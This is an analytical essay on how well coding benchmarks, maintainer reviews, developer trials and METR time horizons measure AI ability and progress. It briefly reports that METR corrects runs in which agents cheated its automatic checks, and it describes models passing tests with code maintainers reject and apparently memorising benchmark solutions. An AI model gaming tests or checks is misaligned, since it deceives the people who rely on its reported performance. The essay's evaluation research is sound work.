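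On METR's benchmark tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time at hour-long tasks. Its 38% pass rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours is close to what we would expect from that. So the real issues were no harder than benchmark tasks when METR scored them the same way, and the drop from 38% to zero comes from the change in scoring standard.

The zero makes the agent's code look worse than it was. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the original developer had spent. Across all 15 attempts, the average was 42 minutes, roughly half the developer's time. These estimates are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and they exclude the time needed to read the agent's code. Four passing attempts is also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing code were acceptable, all four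 attempts would be unacceptable about one time in sixteen.

METR also cautions that both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than most software has, and that its agent was simple. Reminding the agent to write documentation might have fixed some of the failures. But the attempts that passed the tests had about as many of these faults as the attempts that didn't, which suggests that a model can get better at passing tests without getting better at avoiding these faults.

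### SWE-bench Verified

METR's larger follow-up used SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches changes that break something else.

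For the follow-up, METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR was looking for changes that had passed the tests but that a maintainer would still reject. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

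Even after this correction, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. This is much better evidence than the earlier result of zero out of four. The changes were also much smaller, at about 17 lines for the human versions compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

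METR does not regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The result is evidence against reading a score of 60% as "this agent can resolve 60% of issues on its own".

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the problem statement did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called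 `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the rest but none of these would score about 84%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken this ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress. The remaining improvement was also suspect, because some of the solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue did not, which it seems to have memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

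Others had found fewer faults. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, although its page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue. That result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which deliberately examined the problems most likely to be faulty. Tests that could reject a good solution also make no difference when the solution is bad, as most of the older models' solutions in METR's sample were. As models improve, faulty tests will cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

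OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The broken tasks make the rise in scores a poor basis for extrapolation, although the rise is far too large for them alone to explain.

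### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Paying maintainers to read hundreds of changes is slow, and researchers have to do it again for every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to write down the maintainers' judgement once. Their employer, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The developers listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, which the benchmark calls blockers, as well as less serious ones. A solution that fails on any blocker scores zero. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

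Many of the checks are automatic. For example, the agent must write tests that fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the fix cannot have detected the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch. A language model judges qualities such as readability. This partly answers the worry that nobody can train a model on work that needs an expert's judgement, since anyone who can score mergeable code automatically can also reward it in training. However, the experts spent a week on each task, and they were judging software, where much of the checking was already automatic.

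The standard can be strict. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but in an ordinary review he would presumably have left a comment and had a corrected version a few minutes later.

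Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new ones are things that a careful developer would infer without instructions, such as fixing a bug in every place where it occurs when the request mentions only one. That is close to what went wrong with the refund function, whose authors had needed a sentence about crashes. Every model for which Cognition gives both results did worse on the new version:

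| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

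The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.94, so the old scores predict fairly well which models do better on the new test, but they predict each model's actual score much less accurately. SWE-2 was less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and is more than 21 behind on the new one. This was a small extrapolation, between two versions of one company's benchmark, but the old scores would still have misled anyone who needed to know whether SWE-2 could do the harder work.

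Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November 2026, the highest result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its solutions that a maintainer would merge is at least that high, because unacceptable solutions score zero and acceptable ones can score less than 100%. If the acceptable ones averaged 85%, the share would be about 58%.

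The gap between 49.1% and the roughly 80% that models reached on the older benchmarks also doesn't measure how much code passes tests without being usable, because Cognition's tasks are harder as well as more strictly marked. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which stops companies from training on them but also makes it hard for outsiders to check the marking. Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

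### METR's developer trial

Developers can correct AI's mistakes, so AI-written code that no maintainer would accept may still save them time. METR tested whether using AI saves time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects that they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and then compared the times.

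Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown was surprising because the best models of the time could complete around half of SWE-bench Verified on their own. It is somewhat less surprising given METR's later finding that maintainers would reject much of that work. The developers also knew their code well, so an agent that only matched the much slower outside contractors in METR's earlier experiment would have helped them little.

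The developers' misjudgement is a reason to discount personal accounts of AI's benefits, including Eini's. They thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size could make a small slowdown seem like a speed-up, but it could not explain Eini's account of a month's work done in two days. If Eini's figures are wrong, there must be another reason, such as a bad initial estimate.

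METR (2025) worried that readers would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools were not capable or useful. That would repeat, in the opposite direction, the mistake of treating a benchmark score as a measure of all programming. The trial covered one kind of developer, working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes posts that presented the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost, since METR itself considers the data unreliable.

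The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. One participant did none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

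Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 4% of the time on four of them and 90% on the fifth. If he submits only the first four, the trial will measure a saving of 4%, but the saving on all five is about 21%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound.

Timing the work had become difficult too. Developers often started an agent and did something else while it ran, so the hours they recorded for a task no longer measured how much of their own time it took. Some also used AI for tasks they would not otherwise have chosen, or to write more tests and documentation, so a faster time doesn't translate directly into more value. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The evidence for a speedup is fairly convincing, since people were turning down paid work to avoid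 giving up the tools, but METR has no good estimate of its size.

One way to avoid the selection problem is to let every participant use AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps in total. Scoring was again algorithmic, based on the script's running time, so a participant could do well with code that no maintainer would want.

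### Whether the gap is closing

METR's follow-up with the maintainers is the only one of these studies that scored several generations of models by both tests and maintainer review. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores, and METR calls the overall evidence for a difference weak.

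A widening gap between test scores and acceptance rates does not necessarily mean that the code passing tests is getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the code that passes its tests. If a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%, its acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points. Forecasters would learn more from whether the accepted share of passing code is changing, or how many months acceptance rates are behind test scores, than from the size of the gap.

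Claude Opus 4 solved hardly more issues to the maintainers' satisfaction than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures now passed the tests and were rejected for poor code instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5, from about the same period, was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. This looks more like code quality lagging behind test performance than like a fixed barrier, and the difference between GPT-5 and the Claude models suggests that the lag depends on what a company chooses to work on.

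Together with the change in METR's trials and the latest FrontierCode scores, this makes it likely that models have become much better at writing usable code since early 2025. It doesn't establish that the gap has narrowed, because test scores also rose over that period and the newest model METR's maintainers reviewed dates from September 2025. A forecaster who halves today's test scores is therefore using a correction based on models more than a year old.

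METR notes that maintainers could also change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. Documentation and tidy formatting exist largely to help whoever reads a file next, and if that is usually another agent, maintainers might stop insisting on some of them. METR thinks this is fairly unlikely, since large projects need order no matter who works on them. If it did happen, acceptance rates would rise without any improvement in the models.

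## Time-horizon measurements in software and other domains

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it measures little of the pace of progress once models get near the top, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizons instead measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has no upper limit. Length here means how long a task takes people, and researchers can time people at almost any kind of work, so time horizons can also be compared between software and other fields.

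### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, using about 170 tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours. In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be to write a single function, and a longer one to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic check of the answer.

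METR first pays experienced professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

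An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated the automatic check, and corrects their scores. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half.

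On METR's original tasks, *β* averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55 (e^−0.6). An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has odds of 0.55 to 1 on a 200-minute task, a success rate of about 35%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, so log₂(h/t) must be ln 4 / 0.6, or 2.31, which corresponds to a task that takes a person about 20 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to the quarter that Ho used.

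In log-odds, the formula is β·log₂(h) − β·log₂(t). This is the earlier model with family effects, using human time as the measure of difficulty, so a rise in the horizon could come from general ability or from the family effect for software.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write in stages. Doing many short tasks also doesn't count as doing a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, whereas tracking down a fault in a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem, may be one long task.

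A model with a two-hour horizon will often succeed on every attempt at one two-hour task and fail on every attempt at another, rather than succeed about half the time on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the standard curve were right.

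Retrying therefore helps less than the 87.5% success rate calculated earlier for three independent attempts would suggest. If the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, three attempts succeed on about 62.5% of tasks. But a user who learns which tasks the agent reliably completes can depend on it for those, even though their length is close to its 50% horizon.

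METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do every eight-hour task, let alone every job. First, its timings come from people new to the task. A contractor might need two hours to add a loyalty scheme to a shop's database code when the person who maintains it would need 20 minutes, and METR would call that a two-hour task. Second, the tasks come from only a few fields. Third, the tasks have a clear specification and a result that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

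Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, mainly criticizes METR's tasks for being too clean. It points out that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR had itself reported that agents did worse on messier tasks. Witkin's figure is a strong objection to reading the horizon as the length of office work an agent can take over, but a weaker objection to using the trend, because a model could start lower on messy tasks and still improve on them just as fast.

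### Nine benchmarks from other fields

METR's tasks alone can't show whether other fields follow the same trend. In July 2025, METR compared nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many models. The benchmarks covered competitive programming, contest mathematics, difficult science questions, the use of websites and desktop programs, and questions about videos. METR also looked at Tesla's self-driving system, which needed a separate method because its natural measure is the time between failures.

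The human completion times varied a lot in quality. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, had taken a well-known American mathematics contest four times and estimated how long a test-taker should spend on each question. For an easier mathematics benchmark, he built a small app and timed himself. For OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer use, METR used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, increased to account for the 28% of tasks that people had failed.

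Where scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels existed, METR estimated *h* and *β* together. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6, because one number can't determine two unknowns. This assumption matters most when a model's score is far from 50%. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model succeeds on 90% of them. With a *β* of 0.6, its horizon is about 25 minutes, but with a *β* of 0.3 it is more than five hours. If the model succeeds on 40%, the same change in *β* shortens the horizon from about 1.3 minutes to 0.8.

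METR found that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Its own software tasks were in the middle of these ranges, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling once in about 20 months. None of the fields showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

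METR doubted that poor tools fully explained the short horizons on computer-use tasks. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software might fix without making the model smarter. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where the agent could read a web page's structure as text and had less need to aim a cursor.

The method did not work for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which can't sensibly be compared with 100 minutes of programming. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments in it, so a longer film doesn't necessarily require more steps. METR checked this by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how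 much of each video is relevant. Even the length of the relevant part was almost unrelated to success.

A similar problem appeared within software on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR found this surprising because the jobs looked much like those in its own tests. Neither price nor video length can therefore replace human working time. Working time may also be a poor predictor of AI success in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between the two on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where that relationship is weak, a percentage score is more informative than a horizon.

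METR called each benchmark's result fairly noisy and put more trust in the overall pattern. But the benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of them measure. METR also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and suspected that the selection effects described earlier bias them towards fields where progress is fast.

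### What a fifty-fold gap means

Suppose the software horizon is 100 minutes and the computer-use horizon is 50 times shorter, at two minutes. With a *β* of 0.6 for both, the formula gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 12% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| 200 minutes | 35% | 2% |

An agent that completes half of 100-minute programming tasks would complete about one in thirty on-screen office tasks of the same length.

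The exact figure of 3% is sensitive to *β*, though, and would be about 16% with a *β* of 0.3. It also depends on the shape of the curve. If an agent had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of work, as in the earlier calculation about backend services with 42 operations, success would fall exponentially, as 2^(−t/h). Success at twice the horizon would be only modestly lower, at 25% instead of 35%, but at 50 times the horizon it would be about one in a quadrillion.

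*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. The curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper calls METR's curve a convenient form that doesn't explain how reasoning fails as problems get harder. Such a curve is good enough for ranking models, but it gives little support to predictions about tasks many times longer than the horizon.

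A delay is a more robust way to describe the gap. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, or roughly the two years calculated earlier, and model dates give a similar answer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a software horizon of about four minutes, and the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025. Someone who knew the delay would stay constant could forecast computer-use horizons fairly well from software horizons.

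Self-driving fell further behind software over time. Software's time horizon was doubling about three times a year and that of Tesla's system 0.6 times, so the ratio between them grew about fivefold each year. The difference in rates soon matters more than the initial gap. A two-minute horizon that doubles every four months exceeds 1,000 hours after five years, but at Tesla's rate it reaches only 16 minutes. METR's comparison included few fields with short horizons, and METR said it didn't know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

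### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's own results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *f*, which has to rise or stay level but can otherwise take whatever shape the data suggest:

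log-odds of success = αⱼ − β · f(log₂ t)

Each model *j* has its own ability αⱼ, while all models share *f*. A second version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and lets tasks in the same family share some of that difference, so that twelve similar puzzles don't count as twelve independent pieces of evidence.

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Among these tasks, one that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

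To check that the more flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, the statisticians divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions of the curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

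Nguyen and Fithian correct METR's chart without undermining its main result, and they state that they do not challenge the exponential trend. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, the estimates matched METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. So METR's numbers seem to measure ability at software tasks very well, even where they give the wrong length for the tasks a model can do.

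The comparison between fields is more vulnerable to this problem. Going from 2 minutes to 100 crosses the whole flat stretch, which accounts for almost four of the 5.6 doublings. If computer-use tasks had the same curve as software tasks, the fifty-fold gap would greatly overstate the difference in ability, and a modest improvement could close most of the gap. But the curve is based only on software tasks, and computer use might have a flat stretch somewhere else or none at all.

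Difficulty could also rise unevenly with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours that current tasks reach. If a one-week task is barely harder for a model than a one-day task, a small improvement could make the horizon several times longer. If weeks of work require something new, such as revising a plan after learning that its purpose has changed, the horizon could stall while models kept getting better at shorter tasks. Past data can't settle this, because nobody has measured tasks that long in the same way.

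### Few long tasks and many companies training

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long people would need for the long ones. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

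Having so few long tasks also makes the horizon easier to inflate. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so getting one or two more right would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, so a company could improve its position on the chart by training on exercises in those subjects.

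METR keeps tasks private, which prevents companies from training on the answers but not on similar exercises. When METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models with its larger set of tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the earlier results hadn't depended on a few unrepresentative tasks. Horizons have also grown similarly on other organisations' benchmarks, so companies probably didn't produce the trend by training for METR's tasks, although they have reasons to train for the other benchmarks too.

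A model trained on many cybersecurity exercises really is better at cybersecurity, and its time horizon there is correct. But this does not imply the same improvement in lease drafting, because such training may mainly raise the family effect for software.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons he derives for METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

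These gaps are about as large as the one METR found between software and computer use, and here both sides concern the technical work AI does best. However, Naam took the longer horizons from estimates that convert scores on Epoch AI's general index into METR's units, not from METR's measurements, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable at those lengths. The conversion could therefore account for part of the gaps. The rest is what one would expect if clean tasks are easier than messy ones, and it is a good reason not to read an extrapolated horizon as the length of assignment a company can delegate to AI.

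### Longer tasks and research judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. Some of the abilities it measures are still improving exponentially.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, which AI would need to take over AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

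In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The software results alone gave no reason to expect these errors.

For its September assessment of the next version, METR (2026) used three tasks that differ in how easily they can be scored. The first was to train a small language model on a limited budget, scored by speed. The second asked for open-ended research and a written report, and the third tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited this claim to verifiable tasks. The claim rested mainly on the training task and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to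 review and edit METR's summary.

All this fits the argument that AI does best at work that a program can check. A badly designed evaluation may run perfectly and produce a score but measure something nobody needed to know, and somebody at METR has to recognise that flaw.

METR's researchers may have set a high standard for "useful", though. Most evaluations people propose would probably also fail to meet it. For a fair comparison, the same staff would need to grade human designs without knowing who wrote them.

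Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide progress. Before GPT-5, nearly every attempt to reproduce an experiment failed, even though the number of requirements met kept rising. If no model has produced a useful design, the success rate is zero, and METR's formula can't convert that into a time horizon. Partial credit would show whether models are getting closer to a useful design, which a forecaster would need to know before applying the software doubling time to that kind of work.

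## Correlations between benchmarks and training experiments on transfer

Models that do well on coding tests usually also do well on tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. If all these tests draw on one underlying ability, progress in code is a good sign of progress elsewhere. But companies could produce the same pattern by training many separate abilities at once, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of a shared ability. Researchers can test this more directly by training a model on one subject and seeing whether it improves at others.

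### How researchers extract a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale every column to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, it is a general factor, and models that are above average on it tend to be above average on each benchmark.

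The first component's share of the total variance measures how well a single number summarises the table. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. It is 1/*K* if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The formula gives a share of 81% for that average, and the actual share was 79.4%.

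Some components are only noise, so researchers repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers and keep only the components that account for more variance than random ones would. Zhu's first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while the first component of a random table almost never exceeds 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 required to keep it, so Zhu kept one factor.

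Principal component analysis treats all variation as shared. If one benchmark has an unusual answer format that causes certain models to make mistakes, those mistakes affect the estimate of their ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that factor analysis avoids this by giving each benchmark its own error term. In Zhu's factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

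Other recent estimates vary considerably. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the first factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, from a more varied set of benchmarks that includes tests of video and desktop use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

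The share of variance explained by the first component may be falling. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explained 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. (Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer.) Companies beginning to specialise would cause a fall like this, but the 64% figure is based on only four models.

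The second component depends heavily on which benchmarks are in the table. Krakauer's second component separates school mathematics and short programs from harder mathematics and science. Epoch AI's separates agentic tasks from vision and advanced mathematics, and it is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. Epoch AI's component is only borderline significant.

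When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, command-line programming and professional office tasks loaded on the same factor. This grouping would strengthen the case for extrapolating from code to office work. However, none of Zhu's criteria justified three factors, and Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis to test on new data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, since benchmarks that were hard in 2021 are useless for the models of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way of putting them all on one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They assume that model *m* scores on benchmark *b* according to

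score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an *α* of 4, the formula predicts 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

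The researchers fitted *C*, *D* and *α* to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Since only differences between *C* and *D* matter, the researchers also had to set a zero point and a unit, and they used one easy benchmark for both.

The formula gives each AI model a single number, which amounts to setting every family effect in the earlier statistical model to zero. Ho and colleagues know that these effects are not zero but chose the formula for simplicity, and it still works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predicted and actual scores have an average R² of 0.81. The index also predicts METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, whereas SWE-bench Verified alone predicted them worse than guessing the average would have. The samples of models were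 small, but a broad mixture of tests predicted even this software measure better than one coding benchmark did.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted from the model's general capability, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

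### Why a high correlation does not prove transfer

A company could spend half its training budget on programming exercises and half on contract exercises, with neither helping the other. Its five yearly models might score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on code and 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 on contracts. The correlation would be perfect, and one component would explain all the variance, without any transfer. If the company stopped paying for contract exercises, the contract scores would stop rising while the coding scores continued to rise.

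Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation of the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Epoch AI reads Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, although they might spend that way even if training generalised well.

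A forecaster can still use the correlation if the contingent explanation is right, but only while companies keep paying to improve all capabilities together. They are less certain to keep paying for work that has a small wage bill or results that can't be graded cheaply.

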